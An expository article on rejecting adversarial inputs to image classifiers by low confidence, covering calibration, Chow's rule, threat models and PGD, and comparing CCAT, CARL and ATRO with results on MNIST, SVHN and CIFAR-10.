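# Rejecting adversarial inputs by low confidence: methods, attacks and limits

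## Adversarial examples, confidence and the option to reject

Confidence-based rejection is a defense in which a machine-learning classifier returns a label only when its confidence in that label reaches a fixed threshold. The idea dates from the 1950s, when the concern was ambiguous inputs. More recently, researchers have applied it to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They hope that the classifier will have low confidence in the wrong label and so reject the input. This fails with an ordinary image classifier, because an attacker can make it nearly certain of a wrong label. Defenses therefore change how the model learns, and researchers disagree about how much this can achieve.

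Most of the experiments concern image classifiers. Many use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks.

### Scores, probabilities and confidence

For each input, a neural-network classifier computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

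With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model outputs the class with the highest probability as its label, and that probability, here 0.67, is the confidence.

The formula does not guarantee that a label with confidence 0.67 is right two times in three. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level c, it correctly labels a fraction c of the inputs to which it assigns that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as their error rates fell. The simplest remedy it tested, temperature scaling, divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing the label.

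Calibration describes a model's average behavior over a population of inputs, and it can fail when the population changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated when the test data drifted away from the training data. An attacker can do more harm than drift by searching for inputs on which the model is confident and wrong. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs may be defenseless against such inputs.

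### Adversarial examples and threat models

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) specified this with a threat model, a set of allowed perturbations for each input. The set usually contains every perturbation whose size, measured in a given norm, is at most the perturbation budget epsilon (ε).

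Digital images commonly store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, in the L-infinity norm, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 steps on the original scale. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), and the same change has very different sizes under the four common norms.

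| Norm | What it measures | All 3,072 values shifted by 8 steps | One value shifted from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change to any single value | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| L0 | number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |

The single bright dot in the last column far exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but it is the smallest possible change in L0 because it alters only one pixel.

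*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using only a linear model. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by εmn. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and m = 0.05, the score rises by 4.8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the odds of that class against any class whose score has not changed grow about 120-fold. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum. Confidence is a weak safeguard by default because it comes from the same scores as the label, so whatever changes one also changes the other.

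Deep networks are not linear, so attackers search for the perturbation step by step. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the model's loss, taken with respect to the input, gives the direction in which to nudge each value so that the correct label becomes less probable. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed set, moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and projects the result back into the set:

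$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true label, and Π for the projection. With steps of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel's red value that starts at 120 and keeps rising reaches 128 after four steps, and the projection then holds it there. "PGD-10" means ten steps. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around an image, the runs ended at very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss.

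Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. At each step PGD perturbs the training images against the current model, and the model then learns the correct labels of the perturbed images. In symbols, training looks for the parameters that minimize the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labeled 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same wide architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. Results have improved somewhat since. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at a budget of 8/255. For a different selection of models, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 27–64% and clean accuracy of 82–94%, and finds that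 they lose substantial clean accuracy even compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. The best of these classifiers still mislabels about three in ten images under attack, and a reject option might catch these mistakes.

### From Chow's rule to a threshold

The classical rule for when a classifier should reject an input comes from Chow, whose first paper on it appeared in 1957. Let an error have a loss of 1, a correct label 0 and a rejection c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when 1 − p exceeds c. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the rule in its usual form, which is to reject when the highest class probability is below 1 − c. A hospital that considers one misread scan as bad as ten referrals to a radiologist has c = 0.1, and should reject every scan whose highest class probability is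 below 0.9. With two classes, c must be below 0.5 for the rule to reject anything, because guessing at random has an expected loss of 0.5.

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn against using it when the probabilities are estimated from data, as they always are in practice. Calibration partly addresses this problem. If a model is calibrated and rejects everything below a threshold t, its accuracy on the remaining inputs is at least t, as Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. But this guarantee is also an average over the data distribution.

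The rule also requires a penalty for rejection, and often nobody can specify one. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with dropping explicit penalties and studying the trade-off between coverage and selective risk instead. In this framework, called selective classification, coverage is the share of inputs that the model accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A model that accepts 800 of 1,000 inputs and mislabels 16 of those has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the trade-off: fixing the risk and maximizing coverage, or fixing the coverage and minimizing risk. Someone who wants 80% coverage can set the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on held-out data, as Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues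 describe in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025).

Rejecting low-confidence inputs works well when the inputs are ordinary. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) had a trained network reject as many inputs as needed to meet a risk level chosen by the user. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, they could guarantee a top-5 error (the right class is missing from the model's five best guesses) of 2% with probability 99.9%, while still classifying almost 60% of the inputs (the coverage).

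Researchers working on adversarial examples set the threshold slightly differently, by the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the model accepts. Suppose a model labels 1,000 held-out clean images correctly. A threshold at 99% TPR may reject at most the 10 least confident, and one at 95% TPR at most 50. The calculation uses only clean images, so the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele require 99% in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020) because they consider it unacceptable to reject many clean images that the model would have labeled correctly. Pang and colleagues use 95%, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

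### Counting errors when a model may refuse

For a classifier that labels every input, robust error is the share of test inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation results in a wrong label. Leaving an input unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so every mistake on an unmodified test input also counts toward robust error.

With a reject option the count has to change. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines robust error with detection, where ⊥ stands for a rejection and f for the classifier together with its reject option:

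$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_n)\neq y_n \;\text{ or }\; f(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}\big]$$

Under robust error with rejection, an input counts as an error if the model mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts some perturbed version with a wrong label. Rejecting a perturbed version does not count as an error. Plain robust error does not allow rejection, so the model must label every input.

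| Images | Clean version | Allowed perturbations | Robust error? | Robust error with detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right label, accepted | label never changes | no | no |
| 5–7 | right label, accepted | some give a wrong label, always below the threshold | yes | no |
| 8 | right label, accepted | one gives a wrong label above the threshold | yes | yes |
| 9 | right label, rejected | label never changes | no | yes |
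| 10 | wrong label, accepted | wrong from the start | yes | yes |

Robust error is 5 in 10, or 50%, and robust error with detection is 3 in 10, or 30%. The reject option removes the errors on images 5 to 7 but adds one on image 9, which the model would otherwise have labeled correctly under any allowed attack. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a model that rejects everything has a robust error with detection of 100%.

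Stutz and colleagues instead divide the number of images that have an accepted, wrongly labeled version by the number that have any accepted version. Here that gives 2 out of 9, or 22%, if no perturbation lifts image 9 over the threshold. Clean rejections no longer count as errors, and the fixed TPR prevents a model from getting a good score by rejecting too many inputs. The same model can thus have a robust error of 50%, 30% or 22% depending on the formula, so comparing papers requires first checking which formula each one uses.

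### Why a threshold does not protect an ordinary classifier

Pang and colleagues tested the simplest version of the idea by training a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with adversarial training. They measured accuracy with and without a confidence threshold at 95% TPR. The last column gives the accuracy among accepted inputs.

| Training | Test inputs | Accuracy, no rejection | Accuracy at 95% TPR |
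|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 95.36% | 98.40% |
| Ordinary | PGD-10 | 0.22% | 0.18% |
| Adversarial | clean | 82.67% | 87.39% |
| Adversarial | PGD-10 | 53.58% | 57.23% |

On clean images, the ordinary network's confidence is a good indicator of whether its answer is correct. The figures imply that the threshold rejects about two thirds of its mistakes and 5% of its correct answers. Under attack, the same threshold does not help. Accuracy on the accepted images falls slightly, so the model must be rejecting its few remaining correct answers at a higher rate than its wrong ones.

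*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) states that abstention improves reliability when the system can rank inputs by how likely it is to be correct. PGD breaks this condition. It lowers the probability of the true class, and in an ordinary network nearly all of that probability moves to one wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect in 2014 with a single gradient step on CIFAR-10. Their network mislabeled 87.15% of the perturbed images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. An adaptive attack, which is designed with the rejection rule in mind, can defeat rejection completely. When Stutz and colleagues directly maximized the confidence in a wrong class, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 100% at 99% TPR.

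The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues suggests a deeper reason. It separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fall between classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training set, and it places adversarial examples under novelty. A classifier trained only to predict labels can signal ambiguity, but it doesn't estimate how unusual an input is, so it can still assign a confidence near 1 to an image far from all its training data.

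Adversarial training partly fixes this. Pang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network was well calibrated on PGD-10, the attack used in training, so its confidence helps identify which attacked images it gets wrong. Still, the threshold raises accuracy on accepted images by less than four percentage points, and the network mislabels more than four in ten of the images it accepts. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to label perturbed images correctly with high confidence, but doesn't teach it to be less confident on the images it gets wrong.

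A model can be trained to give low confidence on adversarial inputs. A robust classifier has to find the correct label under every allowed perturbation, whereas a model that may refuse only has to avoid being confident in a wrong label. This seems easier, and confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), from Stutz and colleagues, builds on the idea by teaching the model to make near-uniform predictions on perturbed images. Tramèr reports that researchers have largely considered detecting perturbed inputs easier than classifying them correctly, and argues that they are mistaken. Doubts persist in *Learning to Verify* (2026), which favors comparing the behavior of several models over relying on a single confidence estimate.

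## Training a classifier to be unconfident on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct label everywhere within the perturbation budget, but it does not constrain the network's predictions on larger perturbations. Stutz and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by following their predictions along the direction of an attack. The networks often switched to a wrong label just outside the budget while remaining highly confident. Stutz and colleagues designed CCAT to make confidence fall as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject inputs that the network mislabels.

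### Why "don't know" should extend further than a label

A label is correct only near the images it belongs to. Suppose we gradually blend a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. "Cat, with confidence 0.99" is right at the start and wrong at the end, and a network that has learned to keep giving that label as the image changes has not learned where to stop. If we blend the cat into random static instead, no label is right at the end. "Don't know" is a sensible answer for both the static and the middle of the blend. It is a bad answer only close to real photographs, where the training data are.

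Real photographs also occupy very little of the space of possible images. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out that most of the input space is empty, so a classifier gets no training there and its labels are arbitrary. They proposed teaching the classifier to reject inputs from that space.

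Stutz and colleagues illustrate the difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by gradually blending an image of a 2 into an image of a 7. The adversarially trained network is highly confident in some digit throughout, even where the blend looks like neither. The CCAT network soon assigns nearly equal confidence to all ten digits, and becomes confident again only close to the 7.

Training a network to predict a uniform distribution on perturbed inputs also tolerates more error than training it to predict the correct label. A network that extends the label imperfectly to new perturbations gives a wrong label, but one that extends the uniform distribution imperfectly may only raise its highest probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and a threshold of 0.4 still rejects the input. Stutz and colleagues therefore expected a network trained on one kind of perturbation to reject others too, and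 their tests with other norms mostly confirmed this.

### Three forerunners from 2017

The simplest way to teach a network to reject adversarial inputs is to add a class for them. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) trained a network normally and attacked it on its own training images. They then trained a new network on two thirds clean and one third attacked images, with all attacked images labeled as one extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, the new network put 99.9% of attacks made with a single gradient step of size 0.3 in the outlier class. For attacks that alter a few pixels one at a time, it put 83.8% in the outlier class and mislabeled the other 16.2%. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

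Training the extra class on one attack did not reliably let the network detect another. A network trained only on the pixel-by-pixel attack caught 96.6% of the gradient-step attacks of size 0.275, but one trained only on gradient steps caught 9.6% of the pixel-by-pixel attacks and mislabeled the rest. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later work broke their method with stronger, optimization-based attacks.

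Hosseini and colleagues also added a class, called NULL, but made its target probability depend on the size of the perturbation. They first measured how many pixels an attacker had to change to fool a normally trained network. If changing 5% of the pixels fooled the network on 30% of the images, then a training image with 5% of its pixels changed got a NULL target of 0.3. The true class got most of the remaining 0.7. With a smoothing parameter of 0.9 and ten digits, its target would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and each wrong digit's would be about 0.008. They varied the NULL target because clean test images also differ slightly from the training images, and a network that rejected every small deviation would perform poorly on them.

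The network kept its accuracy on clean digits (99.46%, against 99.35% with ordinary training), and none of the attacks transferred from another network fooled it. On German traffic signs, under 10% of transferred attacks succeeded. But Hosseini and colleagues tested only attackers who could not see the network's parameters. They also tried training the network to give uniform predictions on invalid inputs, then rejecting any input it classified with low confidence, which is close to what CCAT does. This improved robustness, but they found the trade-off between accuracy and detection worse than with the NULL class.

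Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, changed the training loss to reverse cross-entropy and trained only on clean images. This loss first trains the network to give the true class a probability of 0 and each of the nine wrong classes 1/9. Reversing the sign of every score then makes the true class the most probable and keeps the wrong classes roughly equal. At test time, the model returns "NOT SURE" if a measure of normality falls below a threshold.

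For that measure, the researchers mostly used kernel density instead of confidence. Kernel density is high when the network's internal representation of an input lies close to those of training images from the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, they ran an attack designed to produce confident mistakes and compared clean images with attacked ones. The clean image had the higher confidence in only 0.2% of pairs, but the higher density in 91.8%. Training on clean images alone had left confidence useless against an attack that targeted it. CCAT returns to rejecting inputs by confidence, but includes attacks on confidence in training.

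### How CCAT trains a network

At each step, CCAT draws a batch of images (100 in the experiments), attacks half of them, and leaves the other half clean, with ordinary labels. Without the clean half, little in the training would push the network to predict any class with confidence.

The attack differs from the one in adversarial training. Standard PGD makes the true class as improbable as possible. CCAT's attack looks for the perturbation that makes the best wrong class as probable as possible:

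$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k\neq y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability the network gives to class k, and y is the true class. Standard PGD and CCAT's attack can produce different images. Suppose one perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly, about 0.106 for each of nine wrong classes. Another leaves the true class at 0.35 but raises one wrong class to 0.60. Standard PGD would choose the first, which any reasonable threshold rejects, while CCAT's attack would choose the second, which passes a threshold of 0.4. In training, CCAT's attack takes 40 steps. It keeps a step only if the wrong class becomes more probable, and otherwise reduces the step size.

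Stutz and colleagues then compute a weight λ from the size of the perturbation that the attack found:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The weight is 1 for an unchanged image and 0 for one at the full budget. The exponent ρ, set to 10, controls how fast it falls in between. The training target is a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution over K classes:

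$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda(\delta))\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where onehot(y) is the distribution that puts probability 1 on the true class. With ten classes, the targets are as follows, with a last column showing what a steady decline (ρ = 1) would give.

| Perturbation as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class | True class if ρ = 1 |
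|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 0.910 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 | 0.820 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With ρ = 10, the true class's target has already dropped to about 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, and from half the budget onward it is practically flat. The drop is made this steep so that the network only has to extrapolate a constant beyond the budget. With ρ = 1, the target is still falling at the edge of the budget, and the network would have to extrapolate the decline. On CIFAR-10, where the budget is 0.03, changing color values by a single step out of 255 uses 13% of the budget and lowers the true class's target to 0.32.

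Finally, CCAT updates the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy between predictions and targets, summed over both halves of the batch. For an image perturbed by the full budget, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives all ten classes probability 0.1. If it instead gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15, whether or not the favored class is correct. CCAT therefore doesn't train the network to label heavily perturbed images correctly, and relies on the threshold for nearly all of its protection. When Stutz and colleagues ran their confidence-maximizing attack on CIFAR-10 without the threshold, CCAT's robust error was 95.0%, compared with 61.3% for adversarial training.

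Label smoothing, an older technique, also mixes labels with the uniform distribution, but it uses the same mixture for every image. Pang and colleagues, in their 2021 work on coupled rejection metrics, therefore call CCAT "adaptive label smoothing". They also see a gap between how CCAT is trained and how it is used. The training target sets the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the threshold applies to the highest probability. When the classifier gets an input wrong, the highest probability belongs to another class, and a low probability for the true class does not guarantee that the highest is low. CCAT's attack partly addresses this by searching for large wrong-class probabilities during training, but training can correct only the ones the attack finds.

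### A toy problem that adversarial training gets wrong

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Stutz and colleagues formalize one explanation using a problem with only two inputs. The input x = 0 occurs with probability $p_0$ and always belongs to class 2, while x = ε always belongs to class 1. A classifier can easily label both correctly, but each lies within the other's perturbation budget.

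Let a be the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2 at x = 0, and b the same difference at x = ε. The right answers require a negative a and a positive b. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within each budget:

$$p_0\max\{\log(1+e^{a}),\log(1+e^{b})\} + (1-p_0)\max\{\log(1+e^{-a}),\log(1+e^{-b})\}$$

The first term penalizes the larger of a and b, and the second penalizes the smaller, so any difference between them adds to the loss. The minimum is at $a=b=\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$. There, the model makes the same prediction at both points and mislabels the rarer one, so its error is min{$p_0$, 1 − $p_0$}. Training on half clean and half adversarial inputs has the same optimum.

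CCAT has a different optimum because an input shifted by the full budget no longer has to keep its original label. If λ(ε) is 0, as in the formula above, the target for a shifted input is 0.5 for each class. The clean half of the batch then settles the matter. For $p_0$ = 0.4, the best achievable predictions are:

| Training | Probability of the right class at x = 0 | Probability of the right class at x = ε | Error on clean inputs |
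|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with or without a clean half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| CCAT | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0% |

In general, CCAT's error is zero if λ(ε), the share of the original label that the target keeps at the full budget, is smaller than both $p_0/(1-p_0)$ and $(1-p_0)/p_0$. In this example, λ(ε) must be below 0.67. If it were larger, CCAT would make the same mistake as adversarial training.

The proposition proves only that CCAT is accurate on this example, although Stutz and colleagues present it as a case where CCAT is both robust and accurate. An attacker can turn x = 0 into exactly x = ε, and no model can tell the result from a clean input. CCAT labels it class 1 with probability 0.8, so any threshold low enough to accept both clean inputs will also accept this mistake. The example shows how adversarial training can lose accuracy when the perturbations allowed for different classes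 overlap, but not that low confidence lets a model reject attacks there.

### Confidence-thresholded robust error

Stutz and colleagues score a model by its confidence-thresholded robust error: among the images with at least one accepted version, the share with an accepted wrong label. In symbols, let $A_n$ be the set of allowed perturbations of image n, including no change, that leave the model's confidence at or above the threshold τ. With f(x) for the label and vertical bars for the number of images in a set, the error is:

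$$\frac{\left|\{\,n : f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n \text{ for some } \delta\in A_n\,\}\right|}{\left|\{\,n : A_n \text{ is not empty}\,\}\right|}$$

With τ = 0 the model accepts everything, and the formula reduces to ordinary robust error.

Tramèr's robust error with detection divides by all test images instead, so an image stays in the denominator even if the model rejects every version of it. The formula also affects clean error. A threshold at 99% TPR limits how many correctly labeled images the model may reject, but not how many mislabeled ones. Thresholded clean error leaves out the mislabeled images that the model rejects, while robust error with detection counts all mislabeled images as errors, whether or not the model rejects them.

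### Results on the attack used in training

Stutz and colleagues trained the same small network, a ResNet-20, with CCAT and with two versions of adversarial training. One version, like CCAT, used half clean and half adversarial images, and the other used only adversarial images. The L-infinity budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They also tested downloaded models trained with TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of predictions under perturbation. Every model could reject inputs, using its own confidence threshold set at 99% TPR. For each image, they kept the most successful result from seven attacks, most of them adapted to seek high confidence. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

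| Training | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, robust error | SVHN, clean error | SVHN, robust error | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 100.0 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 7.4 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial, half clean | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 56.0 | 15.5 | 62.7 |
| Adversarial only | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 48.3 | 18.3 | 59.9 |
| CCAT | 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 39.1 | 6.7 | 68.4 |
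| TRADES | 0.1 | 4.0 | – | – | 13.2 | 43.5 |

CCAT should do best on the perturbations it was trained to reject if "don't know" is easier to learn than the correct label, but it beats adversarial training on them only on SVHN, where its robust error is 9 to 17 points lower. On MNIST its robust error is more than four times as high. On CIFAR-10 it is 5.7 points higher than with the half-clean version of adversarial training, the closest comparison. The robust errors come from 1,000 test images, so each CIFAR-10 figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper's text gives CCAT's robust error on CIFAR-10 as 67.9%, but that is the result at 98% TPR; its main table has 68.4% at 99%.

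Robust error includes mistakes on clean images, and on CIFAR-10 CCAT makes fewer of those than adversarial training does. Stutz and colleagues separately report a false positive rate, which measures how often an attacker can turn a correctly labeled image into an accepted mistake. By this measure CCAT does worse still on CIFAR-10, at 59.9%, against 47.6% for half-clean adversarial training and 28.9% for TRADES. On SVHN it still does better, at 35.5% against 52.3% for half-clean adversarial training.

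The comparison with TRADES is less direct because its CIFAR-10 model is larger, with about 46 million weights to CCAT's 4.3 million, and was trained on adversarial images only. Some of TRADES's 25-point advantage in robust error may come from the model's size. But size doesn't explain why CCAT also does worse than adversarial training on the same architecture.

CCAT's clearest gain on CIFAR-10 is in clean accuracy. Before any rejection, the clean error is 8.3% for ordinary training, 10.1% for CCAT and 16.6% for half-clean adversarial training. CCAT thus avoids more than three quarters of adversarial training's accuracy loss, as the toy problem would suggest. With the rejection threshold, the paper's main table gives a clean error of 6.7% for CCAT and 7.4% for ordinary training, but its supplement gives 8.7% for CCAT at the same TPR. CCAT is much more accurate than adversarial training with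 either figure. It beats ordinary training only if the 6.7% figure is correct and rejected mistakes are not counted.

The thresholds help explain why CCAT does much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. To accept 99% of correctly classified clean images, the CCAT network needs a confidence threshold of about 0.85 on MNIST, 0.6 on SVHN and only 0.40 on CIFAR-10. An attack on CIFAR-10 can therefore succeed with much lower confidence in a wrong class. Even the 0.40 threshold would stop almost every attack if the network met its training targets everywhere, because its confidence would drop below 0.40 once a perturbation used slightly more than a tenth of the budget. The false positive rate of 59.9% means that the network often misses those targets, even on the kind of perturbation it saw in training.

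Raising the threshold to 95% TPR, which lets the model reject five times as many correctly labeled clean images, lowers CCAT's robust error on CIFAR-10 only from 68.4% to 66.0%. Many of the successful attacks must therefore reach a confidence well above the original threshold. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which builds on CCAT, describes CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. For perturbations within the training budget, that description fits the MNIST results much better than the CIFAR-10 results.

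## Training a rejector to catch a robust classifier's mistakes

Stutz and colleagues treat every adversarial example as an input that CCAT should reject, even if the model would label it correctly. With an ordinary network, this discards few correct answers. But an adversarially trained network labels about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a perfect detector of perturbations would reject all of them. Pang and colleagues argue that a model should instead reject the inputs it would mislabel, whether or not anyone has perturbed them.

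### Learning to abstain and to classify together

In Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), the method that Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, proposed, a single network learns both tasks. It has an extra "abstain" class, a, and two kinds of error. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can perturb, within the budget, so that the network gives a wrong label without abstaining. The goal is to minimize

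$$R_{\text{nat}} + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}$$

where the user chooses λ. Abstaining on a clean input is as bad as mislabeling it, while abstaining on a perturbed input is free.

Both errors are counts, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly, so training uses a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. For clean images, CARL uses ordinary cross-entropy. For attacked images, one of its two surrogates is $-\log(p_y + p_a)$, where $p_y$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities of the true class and of abstaining. Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a cat 0.1 for "cat", 0.8 for "abstain" and 0.1 for "dog". This loss is 0.11, whereas the loss in adversarial training would be 2.30, so CARL does little to train the network to classify the image as a cat.

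The attack must now reach a wrong class without triggering abstention. Laidlaw and Feizi use PGD to maximize a difference of scores, which is positive exactly when the attack succeeds:

$$\max_{i \neq y,\,a} z_i - \max(z_y, z_a)$$

Attacks that directly maximized the training loss often failed because of gradient masking, where the gradient doesn't point toward adversarial examples even though they exist. PGD also sometimes jumped over thin gaps between the region where the network predicts the correct class and the region where it abstains, so Laidlaw and Feizi shrank its steps over time. Networks trained against one version of the attack tended to be weak against another, so on CIFAR-10 Laidlaw and Feizi picked one of two versions at random during training.

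The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, in percent. For CARL, the last column counts an image if any of six attacks succeeds. The network without abstention was tested only against 100-step PGD.

| Training | Clean: right | Clean: abstained | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no abstention | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
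| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, λ = 2 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 13.9 |

With λ = 1, the network mislabels under 2% of clean images. It also abstains on every image of pure noise, although CARL trains it to abstain only on adversarial examples. But reducing adversarial error to about 20% means abstaining on four in ten clean images. A simpler rule from the same paper, abstaining near the decision boundary, offers a broadly similar trade-off. With λ = 1, the best single attack succeeded on 30.1% of images, and all six attacks combined succeeded on 35.8%.

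Tramèr's robust error with detection counts every image that suffers either kind of error. For λ = 1, it must lie between 35.8% and 65.8%, depending on how many of the rejected clean images an attacker can also turn into accepted mistakes.

### Charging for every rejection

*ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option; Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) uses two functions instead of an extra class. The sign of f(x) gives the label, +1 or −1, and the model rejects the input if r(x) is zero or less. The loss is 1 for an accepted mistake, c for a rejection and 0 for an accepted correct label. ATRO minimizes the largest value this loss can take within the perturbation budget. Unlike in CARL, an attack that only causes a rejection still adds a loss of c.

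As under Chow's rule for two classes, c must be below 1/2. It must also be above 0, or the model could reject every input without penalty.

The same limit appears in a simple worst-case problem. Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line, the true class changes at 0, and an attacker can move any input by 8 units. Without rejection, the attacker can push every input within 8 units of the boundary across it, so the loss on each side is 8. If the model rejects everything within 8 units of the boundary, the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted, but can get any input within 16 units of the boundary rejected. If each rejection counts as c times the loss of an error, the loss on each side is then 16c, which is an improvement only if c is below 1/2.

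For training, Kato and colleagues replace the loss with a convex surrogate, the maximum hinge loss:

$$\max\left(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(r(x)-y f(x)\big),\; c\big(1-\beta r(x)\big),\; 0\right)$$

The first term penalizes accepting a wrong label, and the second penalizes rejecting. For a clear mistake with yf(x) = −2, and with α = β = 1 and c = 0.3, accepting (r = 1) gives a loss of 2.5 and rejecting (r = −2) gives a loss of 1. For models that are linear in their parameters, Kato and colleagues also prove a bound on how much higher this loss can be on new data than on training data, but they give no such bound for neural networks.

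The ATRO experiments used neural networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, airplanes against everything else, with c = 0.3. Under attacks of size 8/255, ATRO had an error of 16.7%, against 32.7% for a model with a reject option but no adversarial training. Both rejected about 4% of inputs. This comparison cannot separate the benefit of rejection from that of adversarial training. An error of 16.7% is also weak for this task, because airplanes make up a tenth of the full test set, so a model that always answered "not an airplane" would have an error of 10% under any attack.

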